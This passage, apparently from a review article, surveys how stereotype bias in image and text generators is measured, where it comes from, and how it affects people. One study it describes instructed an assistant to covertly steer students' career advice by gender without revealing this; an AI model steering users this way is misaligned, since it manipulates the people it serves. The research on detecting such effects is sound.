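Two other studies suggest that better software would not fully solve this. For *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled 600 generated portraits without seeing the software's answers. They disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either disagreed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that, for 648 images from a dataset used to train image models, people confused much the same racial groups as the software did. When people cannot agree on what race a face appears to be, an audit has no correct answer to check the software against.

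Auditors sometimes cannot tell whether the image model or the classifier failed. Sambandham and Schön (2026) report in *Embedding Arithmetic* that the classifier found fewer Indian women than the prompts should have produced. They suggest that the image model may have seen too few Indian women in training, or that the classifier may be worse at recognising them.

### The choice of reference

The measured bias can vary greatly with the reference figure, as it does for cleaners. Women made up 20 per cent of the cleaners drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. American statistics divide cleaners into janitors, 29 per cent of whom are women, and maids and housekeepers, 89 per cent of whom are women. The gap is −9 percentage points compared with janitors and −69 compared with maids and housekeepers. Gupta and Brown used a combined figure of 46 per cent, which gives a gap of −26 points.

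Two reasonable baselines can give opposite answers about whether a group is overrepresented. In Wei and colleagues' audit, 6.4 per cent of the faces generated by the Chinese model Wan2.1 were young Black women, slightly more than their estimated 5.3 per cent share of the world population. But young people, women and Black people were all common in the model's pictures, and if those traits were independent, young Black women would have made up 9.3 per cent of the faces, so by this second measure they were underrepresented.

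The world figure is rough because no worldwide statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues instead assigned most countries to a single racial group and used census data for more mixed countries such as the United States and Canada.

Whether a study finds amplification may also depend on which country's statistics it uses. *BAFIS* found no amplification relative to German statistics for February 2024, and four of its five models drew a smaller share of men in technical and engineering jobs than those statistics show. But the earlier studies that found amplification relative to American statistics also tested different models, so the country may not be the only reason the results differ.

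The German comparison is also fairly coarse. *BAFIS* covers 151 occupations but compares them with the workforce in only a few broad sectors, and the matching between the two is approximate. Within a sector, too many men in one job can offset too many women in another. Some German prompts used explicitly feminine job titles, which would have raised the share of women if the comparison counted them.

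### Do the scores match people's judgments?

*BAFIS* is named after the "Battle-Arena for Fair Image Synthesis", a website where visitors compared models. Each visitor saw a prompt with up to four pictures from each of two models and voted on which set was less biased, or chose "tie" or "both are bad". They also voted on image quality and on how well the pictures matched the prompt. The researchers collected 459 comparisons and converted the votes into rankings with the Elo system used in chess.

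The votes only partly agreed with the calculated scores. DALL-E 3 had the most even mix of genders and races, and it also ranked as the least biased model overall in the votes. In the English comparisons, however, Midjourney v6.1 ranked slightly better than DALL-E 3, although its pictures were less balanced. FLUX.1-dev drew almost equal numbers of men and women for the simplest English prompts but ranked fourth of the five models in the votes.

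Some disagreement between the votes and the scores is expected because they measured different things. The scores compared the pictures with an even split, while *BAFIS* describes the votes as judgments of how the pictures compared with society's expectations. Visitors also judged gender and race together in one vote, so FLUX.1-dev's overwhelmingly White faces may have outweighed its balance of men and women. Four pictures per model are too few to show what a model usually produces, and the 251 English comparisons provide only about 25 for each pair of models, so Midjourney's narrow lead could easily be due to chance.

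The small number of pictures affects the calculated scores too. *BAFIS* uses the average distance from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5 for gender, and DALL-E 3 scored 0.195. But with four pictures per prompt, choosing each person's gender by tossing a coin would give an average distance of

(⅛ × 0.5) + (½ × 0.25) + (⅜ × 0) ≈ 0.19.

Each term in the sum is the chance of a 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2 split multiplied by that split's distance from an even one. If the researchers calculated the score separately for each prompt, DALL-E 3 did about as well as an unbiased model could. Their baseline for random variation assumes much less variation than four coin tosses produce, which may be why no model reached that baseline.

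### Measuring stereotypes in text

Researchers who audit generated text must turn language into numbers, though they do not have to guess gender from a face. They commonly use four kinds of measurement, each of which can miss stereotypes that another would detect.

Counterfactual prompts are identical except for the gender or race they name, like the requests for bedtime stories for daughters and sons. Hao and colleagues express fairness between the versions as a limit on the difference between two rates:

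rate for one version − rate for the other ≤ permitted error.

One way to measure bias is to compare the pictures generated from prompts that differ only in gender or race. "Male CEO" and "female CEO", for example, should produce sexually explicit pictures equally rarely. Names used to signal gender or race may also suggest an age or social class. The comparison also misses any default that appears in the pictures from both prompts.

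Auditors count pronouns to measure how often each gender appears when the prompt doesn't specify one. As in the animal stories, the result depends on whether they include characters with no gender.

#### Word lists and word associations

Counts based on word lists, such as those for agency and communion, are easy to repeat. However, they miss stereotypes expressed in other words, and they can count "strong" in "strong coffee" as a description of a person.

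An alternative, as in *Marked Personas*, is to find the words that are unusually common for one group. Hao and colleagues describe a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a group occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

association = log[P(word and group) ÷ (P(word) × P(group))] ÷ −log P(word and group).

Here P means the proportion of texts. The result is 0 if the word and group are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that half of 1,000 reference letters are about women, and that "warm" appears in 100 letters, 80 of them about women. The association between "warm" and women is then

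log[0.08 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5)] ÷ −log 0.08 ≈ 0.19.

The measure also picks out harmless differences, so someone still has to judge which associations are stereotypes.

#### Association tests

Association tests, such as the one used in the study of Sora videos, compare embeddings of words, texts or pictures. Irrelevant features such as work clothes can affect the result. The software that produces the embeddings was also trained on human material and may contain stereotypes itself.

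The software used to compare images can change which group seems most affected. Doh and colleagues tested whether the "attractive" faces that image models draw look more like their faces for positive words, such as "intelligent" and "trustworthy", than their faces for the opposite words. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the association was strongest for White men when they used CLIP, a general program for comparing images and text, but strongest for White women when they used ArcFace, which specialises in faces.

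#### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that lets researchers compare models. One widely used benchmark for stereotypes is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Each item describes two people from different social groups and asks a multiple-choice question about them. For example, the passage might mention a man and a woman who applied for an engineering job, and the question might be who is bad at maths. Each item has an ambiguous version, where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the correct choice is "unknown", and a version where the passage does.

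*MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for reducing risks during training, gives the usual formulas. The first step is to set aside the "unknown" answers and calculate the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype:

r = stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown".

For questions with a known answer, the bias score is 100 × (2r − 1). It is 100 if all these answers fit the stereotype, −100 if they all contradict it, and 0 if they are evenly divided. For ambiguous questions, the score also takes account of how often the model wrongly chose one of the people:

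ambiguous bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1).

Models that behave very differently can get the same score. Suppose two models each answer 100 ambiguous questions. The first answers "unknown" 90 times, gives 8 stereotyped answers and gives 2 that contradict the stereotype, so its score is 100 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 6. The second guesses far more often but leans only slightly towards the stereotype. It answers "unknown" 50 times, and 28 of its other answers are stereotyped while 22 contradict the stereotype, so its score is also 100 × 0.50 × 0.12 = 6.

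### Why benchmark scores may not predict ordinary use

BBQ gives a model credit for answering "unknown" to its ambiguous questions, but that option is less useful in much creative work. If someone asks for a story about a surgeon and a nurse, the model has to invent the characters. A model could score perfectly on the ambiguous questions by always answering "unknown" and still make every surgeon in its stories a man.

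*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) adapts BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, to test writing. It keeps each situation but calls the two people "one" and "the other" at the point where the original passage reveals who did what. The model continues the story, and software then answers BBQ's questions about the finished text. The bias score is the share of stories that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it. This test is closer to ordinary use than BBQ, although the software can answer the questions incorrectly.

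Another benchmark, BOLD, gives models the openings of Wikipedia sentences to continue, and software scores the results, for example on how positive they sound. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used 1,000 of these openings per model, covering gender, race, profession, politics and religion. It measures bias as the difference between the highest and lowest average scores for groups within a category. Chance alone tends to make that difference larger when a category contains more groups, so results for categories such as profession and gender are not directly comparable. Few people ask an assistant to complete an encyclopedia sentence, so a low bias score may be weak evidence of how the model writes a reference or an advertisement.

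Papers can also use the same benchmark to run different tests. For BBQ, *MASCRDM* calculates the probability the model gives each of the three answers and picks the highest, without having the model write anything. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* has each model generate a single answer, in most cases with randomness turned off. Its summary score uses only the questions that contain enough information to answer. Those questions test whether a stereotype overrides stated facts, whereas an underspecified request is more like BBQ's ambiguous questions, which leave those facts out. BBQ has also been public since 2022, so its questions may be in newer models' training data.

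Image audits have similar limits. More than half of the 10,226 prompts in Hao and colleagues' demonstration were deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output, so the share of harmful pictures would not apply to everyday requests. Results can also depend on the language of the prompt. When Wei and colleagues gave the Chinese model Kolors an English prompt for a portrait of a person, 46.2 per cent of the faces were women. With a gender-neutral Chinese prompt, the share was 0.3 per cent. An audit that used only English prompts would have missed this almost complete absence of women.

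Some image generators change the user's prompt before using it. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts and, according to *BAFIS*, also translates German ones into English. Its results therefore reflect both the image model and the rewriting. Vandewiele and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only models they could run on their own computers. They could be sure what each model received, but their results may not match what people get from an app that uses the same model and alters the prompt.

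## Where do the stereotypes come from?

Stereotypes can enter a model's output or grow stronger through its training data, the components that process the prompt, the generation settings and any later training. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one of these and keep the rest the same, because any difference in the output must then be due to that change. Such experiments are rare for training data, since they require retraining a model. Most studies instead compare the data with the output, which can show only a correlation.

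### The people in the training images

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a family of datasets that pair web images with captions from the same pages. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes the people in one of these datasets, which has about 400 million pairs. Three AI models labelled the perceived gender and race of people in samples of the images. The researchers trained classifiers on the labels that all or most of the models agreed on, then used the classifiers to label nearly 200 million people.

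About 42 per cent of these people were men and 35 per cent were women. About 28 per cent were White, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not assign a race to more than half, so White people were a clear majority of those it labelled by race.

The captions also differed between groups. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, men were 57 per cent more common than in the dataset as a whole. Black people were 51 per cent more common and Middle Eastern people about three times as common, while White and East Asian people were 22 per cent less common. This pattern resembles the pictures of criminals and terrorists that AlDahoul and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion XL, but the resemblance alone does not prove that such captions caused the stereotypes in those pictures.

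The researchers then tested how well the data predicts a model's gender bias. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in training images with that word in the caption to the share of women in images that two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated for it. The correlation was 0.80, so a straight line through the data accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation between words. Results were similar for CLIP.

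The 64 per cent does not mean that the data causes 64 per cent of the bias in pictures of any particular job. A straight line could also fit well if the model exaggerated every imbalance by the same proportion. The counts also come from related data, because these versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a larger LAION dataset. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant images showed people who were not White.

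Developers now disclose less about their training data. Stability AI, for example, says only that it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a wide variety of synthetic and filtered public data. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the training images to see whether they explain the differences between commercial models.

### The amplification paradox

A model that learns to match its training data should reproduce the imbalances in that data, yet early comparisons suggested that Stable Diffusion exaggerated them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated pictures of 62 occupations and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same jobs. For each job, they calculated

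amplification = |percentage of women in the pictures − 50| − |percentage of women in the training images − 50|.

Amplification here is measured against the training data, not the workforce. It averaged 12.57 percentage points, but most of it came from differences between the training captions and the test prompts. Captions often state a person's gender when it is unusual for the job, whereas the test prompts never state it. For example, captions stated the gender for 68 per cent of the training images of female mechanics, compared with 30 per cent of those of male mechanics.

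Suppose 20 out of 100 training images of mechanics show women. If we remove the images whose captions state gender, about 6 women and 56 men remain, so the share of women falls from 20 to 10 per cent. A model that reproduced this share exactly would show women in 10 per cent of its images when prompted with only the word "mechanic". Compared with all the training images, it would seem to have halved the share of women.

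The table shows how the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 changed as the researchers made the two kinds of text more alike.

| Training captions used in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the job | Short and gender-neutral | 12.57 |
| Only those that do not state gender | Short and gender-neutral | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Short and gender-neutral | 6.76 |
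| Those worded most like the prompts and not stating gender | Short and gender-neutral | 4.35 |
| All that mention the job | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure is so low partly because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points. This test is causal evidence about prompts, because the researchers changed the prompts and kept the model the same. In the other rows, they changed only what they compared the pictures with.

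The study left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training images and the generated pictures, so it cannot explain reversals such as the mostly male teachers that Gupta and Brown found. Low amplification also does not mean that the pictures are free of stereotypes, since a model can reproduce an imbalance in its training data without amplifying it.

### The text encoder

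Before an image model generates an image, a component called the text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained separately on unpublished data. Stereotypes can therefore come from the encoder as well as from the images used to train the rest of the model.

*FAIRT2V* (2026) examined how CLIP, a text encoder, represents 16 occupations. Even when prompts did not mention gender, their encodings fell into clusters associated with men or women, and the strength of the association correlated with the gender balance in generated videos. The paper calls the encoder the primary source of demographic bias in video models, but a correlation cannot establish that, because the encoder and the rest of the model may have learned the same stereotypes from similar data.

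*LightFair* (2025) provides causal evidence that some of the bias in Stable Diffusion's images comes from its text encoder. Making the encoder's output less biased made the images less biased too. The paper also found that the network that turns noise into a picture amplified the bias it received from the encoder.

### Selecting beautiful images

Stability AI used an aesthetic filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, when it chose training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. The filter estimates how highly people would rate an image's beauty. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited it in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 1.2 billion images with English captions reached the lowest threshold for inclusion, a score of 4.5, but only about 625,000 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality.

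Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach the higher threshold, while those whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to. In the highest-scoring set, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 20 contained "lesbian" or "lesbians", and none contained "non-binary". Most of the ratings used to train the filter came from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, so the filter may reflect their tastes.

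Taylor and colleagues found correlations between captions and scores, but did not test how the filter affects generated pictures. A preference for images of women cannot by itself explain why models draw mostly men at work, though it might affect how the women look. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for longer on the filtered images than version 1.4, yet Seshadri and colleagues measured almost the same amplification in both, 12.07 and 12.57 points.

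### Guidance and the number of steps

Even after training, the settings used to generate a picture can change how stereotyped it is. One of these settings is the guidance strength. At each step, the model makes one prediction that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it. The software then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + strength × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

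Stronger guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, and it can also strengthen stereotypes. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish images of "a nurse" from images generated without a prompt. If most nurses in the training images are women, those features include looking like a woman as well as wearing a uniform.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small models on deliberately biased datasets. In one dataset, nearly all the young faces were women and nearly all the old faces were men. In another, each handwritten digit usually had its own background colour. When a setting called guidance was weak, the models' pictures followed these patterns less often than the training data did. When it was strong, the same trained models produced pictures that followed them more often.

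The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, using between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent and tended to rise with the number of steps. Image quality levelled off well before the bias did.

Because the trained model stayed the same, this is causal evidence that the settings matter. But no number of steps brought the lawyers close to an even split, so most of the imbalance must have come from elsewhere. In the tests with coloured digits, adding random noise during generation increased the bias. Roos and colleagues had expected the noise to reduce it by producing more unusual pictures.

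### The words around the job title

The words around a job title can also change who appears in the image. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find influential words automatically. A language model, instructed not to mention gender, writes a prompt one fragment at a time. Small classifiers use the image model's internal activity to estimate whether each possible continuation would produce a man or a woman. The program keeps the continuations that sound natural and push the image towards the chosen gender.

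Stable Diffusion 1.5 depicted 58 per cent of artists as men. Adding "focusing intently" to the prompt raised this to 79 per cent, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84 per cent women. For engineers, prompts from the search produced 68 per cent women, compared with 21 per cent for prompts the language model wrote without the search. The method also found prompts that produced lopsided results in two versions of the model that other researchers had modified to reduce bias.

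These experiments show that the wording caused the changes, but they were designed to produce extreme results and do not represent ordinary use. Some of the published examples are also not very neutral. One describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, and another refers to a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being".

For *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) varied the setting and activity instead. They generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 jobs with four downloadable models. Some prompts gave only the job, some added a related setting and activity, and others added an unrelated setting and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. The gender split hardly changed in the jobs with the strongest defaults. For example, nurses were women in about 99 per cent of pictures from every model, and the share varied by no more than 5 percentage points between the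 three kinds of prompt.

Kolli and colleagues chose these jobs to illustrate persistent associations, and associations with other jobs may be more flexible. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, the prompt "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, but "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women.

*ContextBias* also measured how uniform the pictures were in visual features including age, clothing, objects and lighting. A score of 0 means that all the options for a feature were equally common, and 1 means that one of them always appeared. Across all jobs pooled together, the average score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one. Within individual jobs, the average score fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings therefore made pictures of different jobs more alike, but made pictures of the same job slightly more varied on average.

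### What language models learn from pretraining

Language models learn to predict a very large body of text in pretraining, then go through post-training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed bias through both stages in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, using more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs to test whether each copy gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or to a similar sentence that contradicted the stereotype.

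In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7 per cent of pretraining, when the model was also learning basic language skills. Overall bias then changed little, even during post-training. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, but it appeared early in training in both model families the researchers checked.

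They also tested the data's influence more directly by comparing 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, with the other settings kept the same. The models had broadly similar patterns of bias, and changing the mixture had no simple effect. For instance, leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved the two race scores in opposite directions.

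Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On CrowS-Pairs, the models' overall scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. A small change after removing one source of text is therefore weak evidence that the source was responsible.

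*How far can bias go?* (2024) compared gender associations for 220 occupations in a training corpus, Dolma, with the output of an earlier model, OLMo-7B. According to a summary in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), the model amplified the associations in the text. Post-training then made the representation of women and men somewhat more even but left the occupational stereotypes in place. Sentences in a corpus differ from the prompts that researchers use to test a model, which could affect this comparison too.

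### What post-training changes

Gadhia and colleagues tested a newer model, OLMo 3, before post-training and after each of its three stages. In these stages, the model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks that software can check. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the workers' gender.

Compared with the model before post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the example answers, 2.77 times after the paired answers and 3.14 times at the end. If the original model had written about women half the time, the final one would do so about 76 per cent of the time:

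3.14 ÷ (1 + 3.14) ≈ 0.76.

Stereotypes about particular occupations persisted despite this general shift towards women. A model can write about more women in every job and still associate some jobs with women much more than others, which helps reconcile this result with Yahia and colleagues' finding that bias is stable.

The number of women in the example answers does not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts. The original model could not follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person description to continue, but gave the later versions a direct request. The rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is better evidence that training had an effect, because all three later versions received the same prompts.

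When the prompt did state the worker's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after training on example answers, but after the later stages the difference from the original model was no longer clear. So post-training can make women appear more often without making stories about them as varied as stories about men.

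Studies of other models also find that post-training has mixed effects. In *SPAGBias* (2026), Llama 3 8B associated every public space with men before instruction training, but associated some with women afterwards. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction training generally raised the level of expertise in a model's answers but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged. *EuroGEST* (2025), which tested gender stereotypes across European languages, found that instruction training sometimes increased stereotyping and that larger models stereotyped more than smaller ones in the same family.

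### Learning from people's preferences

Developers often train a reward model to predict which outputs people will choose, then train the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A bias in the scores can therefore affect what the generator produces.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models, which are programs that developers use to score images. They took starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender for a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the score, without changing the image model or the prompt. Raising the score from one reward model, ImageReward, turned 76.1 per cent of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people. With another, HPS, the figure was 89.2 per cent. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39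 per cent of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

When the researchers lowered the scores instead, non-White people mostly remained non-White, which supports the conclusion that the scores themselves favoured White people. A third reward model, PickScore, made pictures more sexualised. The share that software flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

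The scores also reflected occupational stereotypes. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs in which most American workers are men, and women's faces for jobs in which most are women. Men's faces also scored higher for many mostly female jobs, but women's faces did not score higher for mostly male jobs. Image generators show a similar lean towards men.

The experiment provides causal evidence about the effect of adjusting the noise. Training a generator on the same scores changes the model itself, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

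Some of the bias appears to come from people's choices. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video models, found gender and ethnic biases in collections of human preferences and examined how these biases pass to reward models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to attractive faces. Many of these models are modified versions of CLIP, and the paper concludes that they came to favor attractive faces only when they were trained on people's choices. This may help explain why Alvero and colleagues found unusually attractive faces in the output of nearly every generator they tested.

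Preference training can also reduce variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how image models can converge on whatever the reward model scores highly. For text, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer answers the original model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If a model already tends to describe nurses as women, training on such preferences could strengthen that tendency. But the same paper found that some models' answers were more varied than the texts they were meant to match, and that further training on examples could correct either too little or too much variety.

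## Do stereotyped outputs change what people think and do?

The argument that stereotyped outputs cause harm by influencing people combines three claims: that people absorb stereotypes from what they see, that AI outputs have this effect, and that the effect lasts or changes decisions. Experiments provide fairly strong evidence that pictures can briefly shift people's associations. The evidence that AI outputs do this is more mixed, though most of it supports the claim. There is little evidence that the effects last or that stereotyped AI outputs change real hiring decisions.

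### What people absorb from online images

Some of the best evidence on ordinary images comes from Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, 423 of whom finished the task. In two randomly assigned groups, each participant looked up 22 occupations from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, while the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants in all three groups rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

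The researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero in either direction. On average, ratings in the image group were 0.06 further from zero than those in either of the other groups, which barely differed from each other. That is a modest difference on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

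One reason is that text can more easily leave gender unspecified. Pictures also seemed to have some further influence. When participants uploaded something that showed or stated a gender, their ratings averaged 0.41 from zero for pictures and 0.35 for text. This second comparison is less reliable because participants chose what to upload, and people with strong associations may have chosen differently.

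The experiment compared pictures with text, not stereotyped pictures with balanced ones. An earlier study by Vlasceanu and Amodio did vary how stereotyped the pictures were. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that study who saw more stereotyped search results for occupations favoured men more in hiring decisions.

### Looking at AI-generated pictures

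AlDahoul and colleagues tested the effects of AI-generated pictures in four preregistered experiments with American participants. Participants saw six pictures, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. The stereotyped pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, and the varied ones came from versions of it that the researchers had retrained. For each question, another 135 people estimated the percentage without seeing any pictures, and the table compares the other groups' estimates with theirs.

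| Participants estimated the percentage of | Stereotyped set | Varied set | Estimate after stereotyped set | Estimate after varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among chefs, dietitians or journalists | All White | Six racial groups | No significant change | Lower |
| Men among accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Half men | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
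| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All covered | Half covered | Higher | Lower |

The paper's summary states that non-inclusive pictures increase racial and gender biases, but the experiment on race and occupations found no significant increase. The evidence for a racial effect comes from the questions about beards and head coverings. Results did not differ significantly between participants told that AI had made the pictures and those told that an artist had.

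These experiments show that six pictures can change an estimate made moments later. They may exaggerate the effect of casual viewing, because participants had to answer questions that drew attention to the relevant features of each picture, such as the person's apparent gender and race in the occupation experiments. The researchers compared the estimates with other people's guesses, not with the real percentages, so a lower estimate was not necessarily more accurate.

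Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked a less direct question and showed the images much more briefly. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. White men made up 85 per cent of the people in the generated pictures.

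The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent, and the difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant. The experiment had only 100 participants in total, but the researchers found the same effect in a follow-up.

#### A null result

The largest of these studies found no increase in bias from stereotyped pictures. In three experiments with a total of 1,881 people, Sim and colleagues had participants use what appeared to be a new image generator. In the first experiment, participants selected 12 occupations from a menu and saw four pictures for each. Depending on the group, all, most, half or none of the pictures matched the gender stereotype. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and phones.

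Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Sorting faster when words for men share a key with words such as "genius" counts as an association between men and brilliance. The comparison group already showed a fairly strong association, and stereotyped pictures did not increase it. Seeing only pictures that contradicted the stereotype reduced it, but seeing an even mix of men and women had no clear effect.

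These results may conflict because the studies measured different things. Glickman and Sharot asked about the occupation shown in the pictures, whereas Sim and colleagues tested whether pictures of physicists and nurses would change a broader belief about intelligence. People may readily update their idea of who does a job without changing what they think of women and men in general. Sim and colleagues also suggest that a short session may not be enough to strengthen an already strong association.

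Generated text can also affect how people judge individuals. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people that used character descriptions from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Stereotyped descriptions made participants' first impressions more stereotyped than they had been without AI, and descriptions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the original bias.

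### Writing with a biased assistant

People who write with AI may pass on its stereotypes even if their own beliefs do not change. *Contaminated Collaboration* tested this with 123 undergraduates, most close to graduating. Each student wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional graduate. The study used four biographies, each with a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

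The researchers randomly assigned students to work without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers instructed the biased one to steer men towards jobs associated with men and women towards jobs associated with women, without revealing this. Students had to send the assistant between 3 and 15 requests and then write the final text themselves.

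Software classified each sentence of the essays as agentic or communal. The researchers then calculated

agency score = agentic sentences ÷ all sentences,

and compared the averages for male and female graduates. They also counted how often the recommended job matched the graduate's gender, meaning that people of that gender hold more than 60 per cent of such jobs in the United States.

| Help with writing | Essays | Agency score, men | Agency score, women | Gap | Jobs matching gender (%) |
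|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 45 |
| Neutral assistant | 41 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 39 |
| Biased assistant | 42 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 71 |

The biased assistant mainly affected essays about women. Students using it recommended mostly female jobs for 70 per cent of the women, compared with 15 per cent among students using the neutral assistant. None of the 42 students using the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. On average, they reported slightly less influence from the assistant on their recommendations than students using the neutral one did.

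This is good evidence that an assistant's bias can transfer to a person's writing. But the researchers deliberately made the assistant biased, so the result does not show how much bias ordinary assistants transfer. The study measured students' writing rather than their beliefs, so a student who adopted the assistant's wording to finish the task would count as showing transfer even if their opinion of women's careers stayed the same.

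The neutral assistant produced no significant gap in agency. *Contaminated Collaboration* suggests that such an assistant might reduce stereotyping, since students who used it recommended the fewest jobs matching the graduate's gender. Their rate of matching was 39 per cent, against 45 per cent for students working without AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The low rate also does not mean that the jobs were balanced, since students with the neutral assistant recommended mostly male jobs for 62 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women.

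Earlier studies of writing with AI have had mixed results. Wambsganss and colleagues found no significant gender bias in students' German peer reviews, but their assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. Baumler and Daumé found that biased predictive text made stories more stereotyped, while suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes did not cancel out the writers' own tendencies. This differs from Allan and colleagues' finding on first impressions, perhaps because writers can ignore a suggested word.

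#### Choosing from what the system offers

A user who asks for a picture often receives several and picks one. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied this choice in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, which reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. People were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped.

Part of this effect is arithmetic, since someone choosing at random will pick a man 75 per cent of the time if three of four pictures show a male engineer. Participants' existing biases also contributed. Making people aware of the stereotypes led some to avoid those they considered harmful, but it did not reduce their choice of those they considered harmless. Warnings may therefore do little to stop people choosing pictures such as a smiling female nurse, which many would find inoffensive.

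### A hiring decision after attractive faces

The simulated hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues measured a decision as well as opinions. The 570 participants first rated the same four candidates so that the researchers could adjust for how strict each person was. They then rated eight candidates whose pictures were unaltered, retouched or AI-generated, depending on the participant's group. These eight were mixed in with 12 real candidates who were the same for everyone.

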